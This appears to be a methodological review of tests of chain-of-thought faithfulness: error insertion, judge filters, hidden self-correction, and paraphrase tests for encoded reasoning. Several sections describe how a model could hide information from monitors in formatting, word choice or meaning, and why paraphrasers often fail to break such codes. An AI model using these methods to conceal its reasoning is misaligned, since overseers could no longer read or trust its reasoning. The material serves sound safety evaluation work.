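Giving the helper a wrong answer to aim for can produce artificial reasoning. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026), Ikram, Huang and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 math word problems with a wrong answer for each, and asked it to write the work of a seventh-grade student who reached that answer through one mistake. They wanted realistic simulated students for testing and improving tutoring systems.

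Ikram and colleagues checked the 26,584 resulting traces in two ways. A judge model, gpt-oss-120b, rated how closely each trace resembled a typical seventh-grader's mistake and gave 67.3% of them the top score. The researchers also trained a small Llama model to follow flawed work without correcting it, then had it continue each trace with the final answer removed. It reached the intended wrong answer for only 42.9% of the traces.

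The checking model accounts for part of the gap. On the original student work, which a language model had also simulated, it recovered the student's answer only 70.2% of the time. If it missed usable traces at the same rate here and never passed a bad one, the true share of usable traces would be about 61% (0.429 / 0.702). Constructing a whole solution that ends in a given number is also harder than corrupting one step, so these rates don't estimate the helper validity rate in a perturbation test. They do show that looking convincing is weak evidence that an error will have the intended effect.

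The judge gave 23.8% of the traces the lowest score, which it was supposed to reserve mainly for incoherent arithmetic and for traces that solve the problem and then add an arbitrary step to reach the wrong answer. Ikram and colleagues call the second pattern "correct-then-fudge". In one example, the trace correctly finds that a package held 10 plastic spoons, then subtracts 6 to get the required wrong answer of 4, although the number 6 appears nowhere in the problem. In a perturbation test, the target model could take the correct answer of 10 from such a trace.

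Some edited traces compute a correct value and then replace it with a wrong one, despite the prompt's instructions and the use of judges. One trace reaches the correct answer of 18, then says "Wait, that's not right" and changes it to 36, even though the prompt prohibited the word "wait". Another passed every filter although it calculates a correct speed of 90 miles per hour and then changes it to 60 for no good reason.

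### Checking the error

Checking length and prohibited words with a script is more reliable than controlling them with a prompt. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) used such checks to test whether weak models could spot errors in stronger models' reasoning. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito had Gemini 2.5 Pro insert one error into a correct chain of reasoning and carry it through to a wrong conclusion. They then required the new chain's length to be within 15% of the original, excluded phrases such as "error" and "incorrect", and confirmed that the final answer was wrong.

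The length requirement alone would have excluded many edits. The share of edits within range was 96.6% on logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT), 68.2% on competition mathematics (MATH) and 54.6% on graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Roytburg and colleagues suggest that Gemini sometimes had to restructure longer derivations to carry the error through.

The rates also differed greatly between the models whose reasoning Gemini edited. On MATH, 98% of the edits to DeepSeek's R1-0528 were within range, compared with 44% for Google's Gemma 3 12B, whose edited chains were typically 23% longer than the originals. Discarding the edits outside that range would leave the two models with different questions, even if they started with the same ones.

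An edit can also pass all three filters and still be a poor test. For example, "6 × 24 = 7 bulbs" is the right length, contains no prohibited word and leads to a wrong answer. Only the third filter, which checks the final answer, would catch an edit that isn't an error or that doesn't affect the result, because the chain would still end in the correct answer of 270 dollars. This filter must use the answer written in the edited chain, or one that the evaluator calculates from the error. If evaluators instead kept only the edits that changed the target's answer, they would be selecting edits by the outcome they want to measure, and sensitivity would be 100% by construction.

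Evaluators can also ask a judge model whether the edited step is false. When Mittal and Arike showed judges one step and the steps before it, the judges flagged most of the inserted errors but also some of the original, correct steps:

| Judge | Inserted errors flagged | Correct steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% |

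These rates are good enough for a useful filter. Suppose 80% of a helper's edits are real errors, and the judge flags the other 20% as often as it flags correct steps. Keeping only the flagged edits would raise the share of real errors to about 97% with o4-mini as the judge, and to about 93% with DeepSeek-V3.1. But the filter also removes real errors that the judge missed. Those may be the subtle ones that a target would be most likely to follow, so filtering can shift the remaining set towards errors that are easier to reject.

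Judges are much less useful when they have to examine a whole solution. When Mittal and Arike asked judges to locate an error in a full chain, the judges reported one in 40% to 55% of the chains that had none. Taşaltı and colleagues found the opposite problem when they asked three other judges to approve or reject complete solutions. The judges approved 93%, 98% and 92% of the solutions with one number altered, compared with 93%, 98% and 90% without the edit. Some of the altered numbers may have been inert, but judges can't verify the edits if they can't distinguish edited solutions from unedited ones.

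The judge therefore needs a narrow task. In *Critical or Compliant?*, the judge was told which error was intended and only had to check whether it was present and whether there were any others. Unintended errors occurred in 3.3% of chains. Most were borderline omissions after edits that introduced a contradiction.

None of these judgements shows that the error affects the answer. Errors in unedited reasoning are often harmless. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about supplied texts, 49.5% of the chains with at least one faulty step still reached the correct answer. Some models relied on facts they already knew, and others corrected themselves later. For arithmetic problems, the evaluator can check an inserted error by calculating its consequences with a script. For other problems, a separate model can continue from the error under instructions to preserve it, as in Ikram and colleagues'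 second check.

### When the answer stays the same

Inserting a real error may leave the target model's answer unchanged because the model repaired the error, ignored the reasoning and solved the problem again from the question, or could answer without any reasoning. A score based only on the final answer does not distinguish these cases.

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Phan, Nguyen and colleagues tried to separate them. They tested Qwen3-4B and three models derived from DeepSeek-R1, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. These models write their reasoning between two markers before answering the user. For each question, GPT-5 wrote the opening of a chain of thought, ending at the first false calculation. The researchers prefilled the target model's reasoning with this text, let it finish, and used a small checking model to score the conclusion of the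 reasoning separately from the final answer.

In one question, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for 2 dollars each. The inserted error is 3 + 4 = 6. The 32-billion-parameter model used the 6 in its reasoning and got 20 dollars, but then gave the correct final answer, 18 dollars. On GSM8K, the three R1 models gave a correct answer after wrong reasoning on 55% to 77% of questions, and openly corrected the error in their reasoning on fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B openly corrected it on 42.7%.

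Phan and colleagues call the first pattern hidden self-correction. In their printed examples, the correction is missing from the reasoning but visible in the final answer, which is a complete new solution that includes the line 3 + 4 = 7. An evaluator can prevent the model from solving the problem again by asking for the number alone.

The researchers then varied the conditions. The table gives the share of GSM8K questions on which the reasoning was wrong and the final answer correct:

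| Condition | Qwen3-4B | R1-8B | R1-14B | R1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20.1% | 55.1% | 77.4% | 74.0% |
| "Wait" added to the reasoning | 3.0% | 21.8% | 31.5% | 30.3% |
| Reasoning ended right after the error | 80.5% | 67.3% | 77.6% | 80.1% |
| Question hidden | 12.1% | 41.4% | 62.0% | 66.8% |
| Answer begins "Based on my thinking above" | 12.2% | 31.6% | 55.3% | 62.6% |
| Newly written problems | 48.7% | 68.5% | 71.2% | 71.6% |

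The word "Wait" prompted the models to fix more errors within the reasoning. The table leaves those cases out, so its low figures for "Wait" don't mean that the models recovered less often. The models are unlikely to have memorised the answers to the newly written problems, because GPT-5 created these by changing the names, numbers and setting of existing ones.

Hiding the question tests whether the target ignored the reasoning, because the target then has only the reasoning to work from. The models still recovered often, and Phan and colleagues conclude that the models were repairing the error, not bypassing the reasoning. But the inserted text in their example gives the 3 eggs and the 4 eggs, so the target can redo the addition without the question. The result shows that these models can repair an error using only the reasoning, but not that they do so when the question is available. The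 drop from 77.4% to 62.0% for the 14-billion-parameter model suggests that the question sometimes helps.

The results are similarly ambiguous in the condition that ends the reasoning right after the error. Phan and colleagues interpret the high rates as even stronger self-correction, but the rates are equally consistent with the target model ignoring a short, faulty opening and solving an easy problem in its answer.

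Evidence from the models' internal activity gives some support to the repair explanation. Phan and colleagues averaged the difference in this activity between runs that recovered from an inserted error and runs with no inserted error. Adding this difference to Qwen3-4B's activity as it worked raised its accuracy after inserted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. But adding it also improved several scores on ordinary problems, so it may make the model more careful in general.

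Two controls can help explain the target's answer. The first is the question-only control, which shows whether the target could have answered without its reasoning. The second hides the question and removes the inputs from the edited step, so that it reads "The shop has 124 bulbs" instead of "6 × 24 = 124 bulbs" and the target can't redo the multiplication. If the target continues from 124 here but answers 270 dollars when it can see the question, the correction must have come from the question. The evaluator still can't tell whether the target noticed the error or never used the step, unless the target wrote the correction down.

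### Errors of matched difficulty

Helpers differ in how often they produce each kind of failure. Suppose a target changes its answer after 60% of valid errors, 10% of blatant ones and no inert ones. If a capable helper writes 80% valid, 10% blatant and 10% inert errors, the answer changes in 49% of cases. If a weaker helper writes 50% valid, 20% blatant and 30% inert errors, it changes in 32%. The correction for failed edits recovers the 60% in both cases, but only if the evaluator measures the change rate for each helper's failures separately.

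A stronger helper can write subtler errors, but it may also be more likely to correct them. Ikram and colleagues asked models to continue flawed student work and preserve its mistakes. Without worked examples, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the correct answer for 70.4% of problems and the student's wrong answer for only 21.6%. The older Claude Sonnet 4 reached the student's answer for 40.4%. In Google's Gemma 4 family, however, the largest model preserved mistakes more often than the smallest (57.6% compared with 42.2%), so evaluators can't predict this behaviour from a model's general ability. The problem matters most when the helper has to carry an error through several steps. Evaluators can avoid it by having the helper write one step and the target regenerate the rest.

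The target's ability also affects the results. Phan and colleagues gave all four models the same errors, but Qwen3-4B openly corrected them many times more often than the R1 models did. An evaluator who gives two targets identical errors may conclude that one relies less on its reasoning when that model is only better at arithmetic.

To match the difficulty of errors across targets, the evaluator can show each target the edited step and the steps before it in a separate conversation, and ask whether the step is correct. Including unedited steps shows how often the target raises false alarms. The evaluator can then compare targets on errors that they detect at similar rates. If a target fails to detect an error even when asked, it is less likely to have silently corrected that error in the evaluation, so an unchanged answer is better evidence that it didn't rely on the step.

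Inserted errors may also differ in difficulty from the errors a target makes itself. In Phan and colleagues' study, models that reached a wrong conclusion on GSM8K without any inserted error went on to give the correct final answer in only about 5% to 11% of cases. This differs from the results for inserted errors partly because a model's own errors occur mostly on questions it finds hard. Roytburg and colleagues found that whether inserted or natural errors are harder to detect can also vary by subject. One of their weak judges, Phi-3-Mini, distinguished correct from incorrect mathematical reasoning with 86.5% balanced accuracy when the errors were inserted and 79.3% when they were natural (guessing gives 50%). On the LSAT questions, its balanced accuracy was 64.6% with inserted errors and 83.0% with natural ones.

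## Paraphrasing without changing the meaning

A paraphrase test checks whether the wording of the target's reasoning carries information beyond its stated content. Fabien Roger's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* (2025) gives the example of a model that records one bit of information by choosing between a bulleted and a numbered list, which would look normal to a human reader, and then uses that bit later in its reasoning.

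Researchers call this *encoded reasoning*, or steganography. Lanham and colleagues suggest two ways training could produce it. If training rewards short responses as well as correct answers, it would encourage a model to pack more into each word. The model could also learn to disguise some kinds of reasoning if training discourages them.

### Two opposite failures

A paraphrase can fail by changing the content or by changing too little of the wording. Suppose the target reasons that 135 of a shop's bulbs work, so the shop can sell at most 135. If the helper drops "at most", the answer may change even though the wording contained no code, and ordinary reasoning will look encoded. If the helper swaps a few words but keeps the layout, punctuation and sentence order, any code in those features survives, so the answer stays the same and encoded reasoning looks ordinary.

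Paraphrasing aggressively enough to disrupt hidden information can also damage the content it is meant to preserve. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write summaries of loan applications that secretly encoded the applicant's nationality. They used six hiding methods and tested two paraphrasers on each. The milder paraphraser failed to remove the hidden information for five of the six methods. The more aggressive one weakened it, but also damaged content relevant to the loan decision in 12% to 24% of summaries, depending on the method.

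Anwar and colleagues distinguish codes in formatting, in word choice and in meaning. A code in meaning might depend on which facts a summary mentions. An accurate paraphrase has to mention the same facts, so it can't remove this kind of code, and even a perfect paraphrase test would miss it.

### The printed example from 2023

Lanham and colleagues show one chain of thought before and after paraphrasing. The original compares light and sound, concludes that being waves is their only similarity, and chooses option C. The paraphrased version ends by stating that both are waves but differ in many fundamental ways, omitting the word "only" and the chosen option. A smaller change near the beginning turns "sound waves travel through matter" into the claim that they require matter, which is true but stronger than the original.

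The helper may not have caused the missing conclusion. It reworded only an opening stretch of each chain and the target wrote the rest, but the printed example doesn't mark where the helper's text ends. If the helper reworded the whole chain, the omission is semantic drift, but if the target wrote the last sentence, it produced the vaguer ending itself, perhaps by chance. One example also can't show how often this happened. Lanham and colleagues estimated how many of their inserted mistakes were plausible, but gave no similar figure for paraphrases.

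Paraphrases that lose a conclusion would not explain the main result, because they should lower accuracy, and accuracy hardly fell. Paraphrases that change too little of the wording are a bigger threat, because they would also leave accuracy unchanged. The helper was told only to give exactly the same information in different wording, not how much of the wording to change.

The test also has little power on tasks where reasoning barely helps. On ARC Easy, a paraphrase could have destroyed the entire chain without lowering accuracy. If paraphrasing had broken a code hidden in the wording, the effect would have been easier to detect on AQuA, where reasoning helped most.

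### Whether the helper sees the question

Lanham and colleagues hid the question from the helper model so that it would not improve the reasoning. A helper that sees the answer options may also state an answer that the original reasoning only implied.

Without the question, however, the helper may misread terms. Suppose a problem calls a number "good" if it is divisible by both 3 and 5, and the target writes that 30 is good. A helper that hasn't seen the definition might write that 30 is a suitable choice. Missing context can also make a standard mathematical statement false. *FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) reports a reworded theorem that says the square of a number's absolute value equals the square of the number. The original applied only to systems where this holds, such as the real numbers. The rewording dropped that restriction, and the rule fails for the complex number *i*, since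 |*i*|² is 1 and *i*² is −1.

One compromise is to give the helper the problem's definitions and notation, but not what the problem asks for or its answer options. A separate judge can see the full question when checking the paraphrase. To measure how often the helper repairs reasoning, the evaluator can give it chains with known errors and count the errors that remain.

### Wrong paraphrases in a published benchmark

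Thomas and Thomas audited MathCheck, a benchmark that includes mathematical problems reworded by GPT-4 Turbo. They gave 129 problems and their rewordings to four models. They flagged a rewording as faulty if all four models solved the original problem and at least three failed the reworded one. This flagged four of the 129 (3.1%), and removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth. The table gives the share of problems that each model solved in both versions:

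| Model | All 129 problems | Without the four flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 95.3% | 98.4% |
| GPT-4o | 94.6% | 95.2% |
| Claude Haiku | 93.8% | 96.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.0% | 96.0% |

The change in ranking is smaller than it sounds, since the percentages imply that GPT-4o originally led Haiku by one problem and DeepSeek V3 by two. The flagging rule also contributes to the reversal. It removes only problems that at least three of the four models failed, so if one model passed a removed problem, that model always loses accuracy relative to the others. GPT-4o had passed three of the four removed problems.

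A rewording that most models fail may also be confusing rather than wrong. In one flagged case, the rewording changed "half an hour" to "30 minutes", and the models answered 2,100 (in minutes) where the answer key had 35 (in hours), which is the same length of time.

The audit also misses errors that don't affect the models' answers. When Thomas and Thomas inspected 40 of the problems by hand, they found four faulty rewordings that the audit had not flagged. In one, "four times as old" had become "four times more", which strictly means five times, but the models still gave the answer in the key. The true error rate is therefore probably higher than 3.1%.

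Some types of rewording are much riskier than others. Thomas and Thomas had GPT-4o vary the logical connectives in theorems from their own collection, instructing it to preserve the exact logical content. Of the 15 such rewordings they audited, seven (47%) were wrong. With so few cases, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 73%.

According to one of the original theorems, a number that divides two others also divides their sum. In GPT-4o's version, a number divides the sum "exactly when it divides each", which is false, since 2 divides 1 + 1 but not 1. The benchmark counted it as a failure when models correctly rejected this statement. Removing the seven faulty rewordings cut the models' failure rate on this type from 22.2% to about 11%.

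These figures are for benchmark problems and theorems, not reasoning traces. A chain of thought may repeat the same fact several times, which limits the harm from one bad sentence. But the longer the chain, the more likely the helper is to get at least one sentence wrong. If it changed the meaning of 1% of sentences, independently of one another, about 39% of fifty-sentence chains would be affected.

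Accurate rewordings can change answers too. Thomas and Thomas looked at 43 theorems that every model judged correctly in the original wording. At least one accurate rewording changed DeepSeek V3's answer on 4.7% of them and Claude Haiku 4.5's on 41.9%. Repeated sampling showed that nearly all of Haiku's changes were systematic. There is no reason to suspect a code in a theorem's statement, so these models probably handle some wordings less reliably than others. A target model could respond to its own reworded reasoning in the same way, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was encoded, even if the paraphrase preserved the meaning exactly.

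### A score for paraphrasability

Counting changed answers misses smaller effects. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, instead measure how paraphrasing affects the probability of the original answer. If p_orig is this probability after the original chain and p_para is the probability after the paraphrased one, the score is:

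Para = (log p_para − log p_orig) / −(log p_para + log p_orig)

The score is 0 if paraphrasing makes no difference and approaches −1 as the original answer becomes very unlikely. It exaggerates changes in probabilities near 1. A fall from 0.99 to 0.97 gives a score of −0.50, while a much larger fall from 0.50 to 0.30 gives −0.27. When the target's original answer has a probability near 1, a paraphrase that slightly changes the meaning can therefore look like strong evidence of a code.

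To validate the score, Liu and colleagues needed models whose reasoning they knew to be encoded. They trained versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think on 5,000 examples for each of three tasks: rearranging strings of bits, calculating dates and finding the largest connected area in a grid. Another small model scored below 20% on these tasks without reasoning and above 90% with it. They trained one version on ordinary reasoning and another on reasoning in which a fixed codebook had replaced digits and key terms with other words. GPT-4o-mini then paraphrased the models' reasoning, with instructions to preserve its meaning and approximate length.

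As training progressed, the encoded version became more sensitive to paraphrasing than the ordinary one. But the effect was clearest early in training and then tended to fade, particularly on the grid task. Liu and colleagues struggled to train models that both used the code and stayed accurate, which may explain some of the irregular results.

The effects were also small. In a comparison of paraphrasers, the average score for encoded reasoning was −0.048 with GPT-4o-mini, and −0.037 and −0.020 with two configurations of Gemini 2.0 Flash. If the original answer had a probability of 0.90, a score of −0.048 would lower it to about 0.89. The scores had a standard deviation of around 0.05, so many chains must have scored close to zero. The score may be useful for comparing averages over many questions, but it is weak evidence about any single chain.

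The procedure allows both kinds of paraphrase failure. Liu and colleagues report no check that the paraphrases kept their meaning. If both paraphrasing services fail, their software falls back on simple synonym replacement, which could change technical terms. An evaluator using the software should therefore record which method produced each paraphrase. They also paraphrase the whole chain and measure the answer immediately afterward, so the target can copy an answer stated at the end of the paraphrase.

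### No code, or an unbroken code

To test for encoded reasoning, Roger had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase 10,000 correct mathematical chains of thought from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Roger then trained one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model to imitate the original chains and another to imitate the paraphrases. The two copies scored about the same on the MATH competition problems. If the original model had needed encoded reasoning to solve such problems, the copy trained on paraphrases should have done worse.

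Training on the paraphrases makes them familiar text by the time the evaluator tests the model. In exploratory work, Roger found that asking the model to divide its thoughts into labelled blocks lowered accuracy by 7%, even without paraphrasing.

The printed samples show clear changes in meaning. In one, the model correctly calculates that csc 330° is −2, then says "Actually, hang on" and checks its work. The paraphraser changed "Actually, hang on" to "This is wrong." It also changed a statement that sin 30° equals ½ to say that it is "about" ½. But such changes should make the paraphrases worse training material, so they can't explain why the two copies performed equally well.

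If paraphrasing a model's reasoning has no effect, the wording may carry no code, or the code may have survived the paraphrase. In the comments, a reader asked Roger how to tell these two cases apart. A code could survive if, for example, a model always writes an equation after a numbered list and the paraphraser turns every numbered list into a bulleted one. A copy of the model trained on the paraphrased text can then learn that equations follow bulleted lists.

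Roger replied that a paraphraser can break the link by using bullets for every list, whatever the original had, or by choosing between the two formats at random. The paraphraser in the experiment was instructed to standardise the text, and its output varied randomly. Roger agreed that it was unclear how much of a possible code this would remove, but expected at least 20%.

From this guess, Roger derived a rough upper limit on how much encoded reasoning contributes to accuracy. If *g* is the accuracy gap between the two copies and *b* is the share of the code that paraphrasing breaks, the contribution is about *g* / *b*. Roger used 0.2 for *b* and put the limit at about 7 percentage points, which implies a gap of 1.4 points. Reasoning as a whole added more than 50 points, so most of its benefit could not have come from a code.

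The limit depends heavily on *b*, which Roger estimated by reading the paraphrases. If the paraphraser broke only 5% of the code, the same gap would allow a contribution of 28 points. The calculation also assumes that breaking a fifth of a code removes a fifth of its benefit. A code that repeats its information could keep its full benefit despite that much damage. Roger acknowledged that the argument was rough and said a gap of about 5 points in a future model would be very concerning.

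Evaluators can measure *b* for a known code by planting it in the reasoning, paraphrasing the text and testing how much information remains. Anwar and colleagues did something similar, and their milder paraphraser left most of the codes intact. A good result on planted codes is still weak evidence about codes the evaluator hasn't thought of.

Anwar and colleagues also point out that the copied model may fail to learn a code from a limited number of examples. Both copies would then perform equally well even if the original model had relied on a code. Anthropic later ran its own version of this test, and in its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 it draws a conclusion only about mathematics. It is optimistic that the result will generalise, partly because mathematics is one of the subjects that should benefit most from encoded reasoning.

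### Checking that the meaning survived

Mathematical reasoning is especially hard to paraphrase safely because one symbol can change a statement's meaning. For example, √x ≥ 0 is true when x is 0, but √x > 0 is not. Each way of checking a paraphrase has different blind spots:

| Check | Method | What it can miss in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparison | A person reads both versions | A changed symbol in a long derivation |
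| Two-way entailment | A model judges whether each version follows from the other | A step replaced by a different true statement |
| Embedding similarity | A script compares numerical representations of the two texts | A reversed inequality or a missing "not" |
| Re-derivation | A second model works through the paraphrase, and the evaluator compares its results with the original | A change that leaves the result the same, or that the second model repairs |
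| Number matching | A script compares the numbers in each version | Numbers that swap places, or a changed operator |

Human readers need precise instructions. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), annotators had to reject a paraphrase if it flipped a negation, changed a number, reversed a comparison or altered how certain a claim was, but not if only its style differed. People can still disagree about logical details. Two annotators who checked 30 of Thomas and Thomas's rewordings reached a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement. They settled their disagreements by discussion.

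A two-way entailment test checks for both omissions and additions. If the paraphrase drops a claim, the original no longer follows from it, and if it adds one, the paraphrase no longer follows from the original. In the divisibility example, the "exactly when" version implies the original theorem but is not implied by it, so the test should catch the change. In mathematics, however, any two true theorems imply each other in the strict logical sense, so the judge has to compare what the two steps state, not just whether they are true.

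*Objects Without Morphisms* (2026) shows that a truth check alone can miss changes in meaning. Its judge accepted all 86 edits that preserved the meaning of a mathematical statement, but also 12 of 24 that treated one type of mathematical object as another and 4 of 19 that replaced an object with its dual, a kind of mirror-image counterpart.

Combining checks gives better results. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) checked paraphrased questions with model judges, an entailment filter and human annotators. Across about 1,250 paraphrases, human agreement exceeded 92% on each of the four datasets, though this reflects the combined procedure, not the entailment filter alone. For reasoning traces, *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 judged 98% of paraphrases equivalent in science, 93% in mathematics and 92% in logic.

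Embedding similarity is the weakest option, because two sentences that differ by one symbol usually have very similar embeddings. Thomas and Thomas note that it misses errors like "exactly when". Le and colleagues found that a similar measure had almost no correlation with human ratings of inserted mistakes.

Re-derivation can catch errors that look minor but change the result. In a small controlled test, a similar audit by Thomas and Thomas flagged all eight rewordings that made a true statement false or a false one true, but missed the one error that left the expected answer unchanged. For reasoning traces, the evaluator should compare intermediate results as well as the final answer. The second model should also have instructions to preserve any mistakes in the original, or it may reject an accurate paraphrase of faulty reasoning.

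A script can check that a paraphrase keeps the original numbers. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash reword problems while copying every number and formula exactly, and rejected any rewording whose numbers didn't match the original. This check would accept "9 − 144" in place of "144 − 9" and reject a correct change from 0.5 hours to 30 minutes. Copying formulas exactly would also preserve any code hidden in the notation.

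Strict meaning checks can have the same side effect, because the paraphrases most likely to pass are those that change the least. Evaluators should also measure how much of the wording changed, and use planted codes to test the paraphrases that pass.

Discarding faulty paraphrases would also change the mix of questions, since difficult reasoning is harder to reword. The annotators in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* corrected faulty paraphrases instead, and the dataset marks these corrections so that researchers can analyse them separately.

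## Style changes that meaning checks miss

A paraphrase can keep every fact and calculation in a chain of thought and still change what the target writes next, because language models tend to continue a text in the same register. When the reasoning contains remarks like "wait" and "let me check that", the target is likely to keep questioning its work. If a helper rewrites the same steps as confident textbook prose, the target is likely to continue confidently and may give a wrong answer it would otherwise have caught. A judge that compares only the steps will miss this change in style.

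If a paraphrase changes the style of the reasoning in a way that makes the target model stop checking its work, the resulting drop in accuracy looks just like one caused by removing a hidden code. An evaluator who has checked only that the paraphrase preserves meaning may then wrongly report encoded reasoning.

### Nine reasoning models after a paraphrase

The largest study of this effect is *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, in which von Recum, Girrbach and Akata edited the reasoning of nine open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used 600 competition mathematics problems that all nine models had solved. They cut each chain at about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of its length, made one of seven edits, and had the same model continue from there eight times. They repeated the experiment with 231 science questions and 326 logic questions.

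Two of the seven edits should have been harmless. In one, the helper added a correct step, and in the other it paraphrased everything before the cut. Three others were misleading: a wrong step, a false mathematical statement, and the start of a chain of thought about an unrelated topic. The last two added noise, either random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. A single helper, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, wrote every edit that took the earlier reasoning into account. It is not a reasoning model, so it doesn't normally write long, hesitant chains of thought.

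One problem is to find a two-digit number such that placing a 5 in front of it gives 12 less than nine times the number. In the printed example, the target's reasoning mentions splitting the number into digits, then raises the possibility that "there's a simpler way to think about it". In the paraphrase, the calculation can use the number directly "for simplicity". The mathematics is the same, but the paraphrase presents a tentative idea as a decision.

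To measure such changes, von Recum and colleagues had the helper classify sentences by whether they suggested an error or something irrelevant in the earlier reasoning. In unedited reasoning, 15.3% of sentences did, compared with 6.8% in the paraphrased text and 7.6% in what the targets wrote after it. Immediately after the other edits, expressions of doubt became more common, but they returned to their usual rate within about five sentences.

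The size of the drop is uncertain because the classifier makes mistakes. On a validation set, it wrongly flagged 12% of the sentences that expressed no doubt. At that rate, most of the 15.3% of sentences it flagged in ordinary reasoning would be false alarms. It must have raised fewer false alarms on the paraphrased text, where it flagged only 6.8% of all sentences. Some of the measured drop may therefore reflect plainer wording rather than a loss of real doubt.

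Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit, though some edits hurt particular models more. The table compares paraphrasing with the other harmless edit on the mathematics problems. The last column shows how much the length of the reasoning changed after a paraphrase.

| Target | One new step, cut at 10% | Paraphrase, cut at 10% | Paraphrase, cut at 90% | Change in length |
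|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 85.1% | 79.1% | 94.5% | −37% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4% | 86.3% | 97.3% | −60% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 93.3% | 77.9% | 96.2% | −61% |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 99.3% | 80.4% | 94.4% | +238% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 99.0% | 81.3% | 96.9% | −62% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 91.9% | 91.3% | 91.8% | +331% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.8% | 83.2% | 97.1% | −35% |
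| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.6% | 99.5% | 99.7% | −22% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.4% | 99.1% | 99.1% | −44% |

With the cut at 10%, six models were 6 to 19 percentage points less accurate after the paraphrase than after the single new step. The other three lost less than one point. Size doesn't explain the difference, since one of the three 32-billion-parameter models lost almost 16 points and the other two lost almost nothing. An evaluator who compared these models on a paraphrase test could wrongly conclude that some of them encode information in their wording and others don't.

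Von Recum and colleagues suggest that less doubt makes the models stop reasoning too early, which lowers accuracy. The figures for individual models fit this only partly. QwQ-32B's reasoning became 44% shorter with almost no loss of accuracy, perhaps because it had been reasoning more than it needed to on problems that even the smallest model could solve. Llama-Nemotron-8B lost 19 points of accuracy although its reasoning more than tripled in length. Phi-4-reasoning-plus also wrote much more after a paraphrase, but all seven edits made it write more, and the paraphrase caused the smallest increase.

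The length measure could exaggerate the shortening. It excludes text that an edit inserted, which after a paraphrase could be everything before the cut. If so, paraphrasing the first 90% of a chain would make the reasoning look 90% shorter even if the target continued as usual. This can't explain most of the shortening after early edits, because with the cut at 10% it could account for only about ten percentage points of the roughly 60% that the paper reports for several models.

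### Meaning, amount or style

Paraphrases that lost content could also have lowered accuracy. The paper's main text describes a manual comparison of 100 paraphrases with their originals, but according to the appendix, GPT-5.1 judged 100 paraphrases from each subject and the researchers then inspected those it had marked as different. The judge assessed whether the two versions contained logically equivalent steps, so a paraphrase that dropped a "hmm" could still pass.

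The science questions provide the best evidence that lost content wasn't the main cause. GPT-5.1 found only two of the 100 science paraphrases faulty. With the cut at 10%, the nine models were on average 11.6 points less accurate after a paraphrase than after one new step. Even if every faulty paraphrase had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, a 2% failure rate would explain only two points. Given the small sample, the true failure rate could be as high as 7%, but that would still leave more than four points unexplained. On the mathematics problems, the average loss was 9.5 points and GPT-5.1 found 7% of paraphrases faulty, so lost content could explain more of that loss.

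The amount of editing is harder to rule out as an explanation. The paraphrase replaced all the text before the cut, while the other edits changed only the last step. A target model that continued from a paraphrase therefore had none of its own writing to follow, whatever the style of the new text.

In the six models that lost accuracy, the loss was greatest with the cut at 10%, where the helper had rewritten the least text. If the amount of rewritten text were the main cause, later paraphrases should do more harm. But a target at 10% still has most of the problem to solve, while one at 90% may already have found the answer. The pattern fits a change of register that affects all the remaining reasoning, though any complete rewrite might have the same effect, even one in the target's own style.

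On the logic questions, Von Recum and colleagues tested the role of doubt more directly by adding "Wait" after each edit. They counted how often at least five of the eight continuations were correct. With the cut at 10%, "Wait" raised this figure by 3.0 points after a paraphrase and by 0.6 points after one new correct step. This suggests that the paraphrase removed something that helped the models check their work. But "Wait" raised the figure by 20.5 points after the unrelated chain of thought, so it also helps models abandon a useless passage. Adding one word also doesn't restore the register of the whole text.

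In another experiment, one model wrote the first 30% of the reasoning and a different model continued after the edit. The table gives the share of questions on which most continuations were correct:

| Model that continued | Opening by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Opening by R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Opening by QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 65.3% | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 90.8% | 94.0% | 93.8% |
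| QwQ-32B | 97.1% | 98.4% | 99.3% |

Which model wrote the opening of the reasoning made a difference of at most about three points. R1-Distill-Llama-8B did as well with QwQ-32B's reasoning as with its own. Another model's writing is therefore not harmful in itself, at least when that model also reasons at length before answering. The helper's paraphrases may have done more harm because they replaced the style of such reasoning with polished prose.

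The prompt probably encouraged the polish. The helper was instructed to preserve every piece of information, but also to make each step follow naturally from the previous ones and leave no logical gaps. A helper can satisfy both instructions by turning a hesitant search into an orderly derivation.

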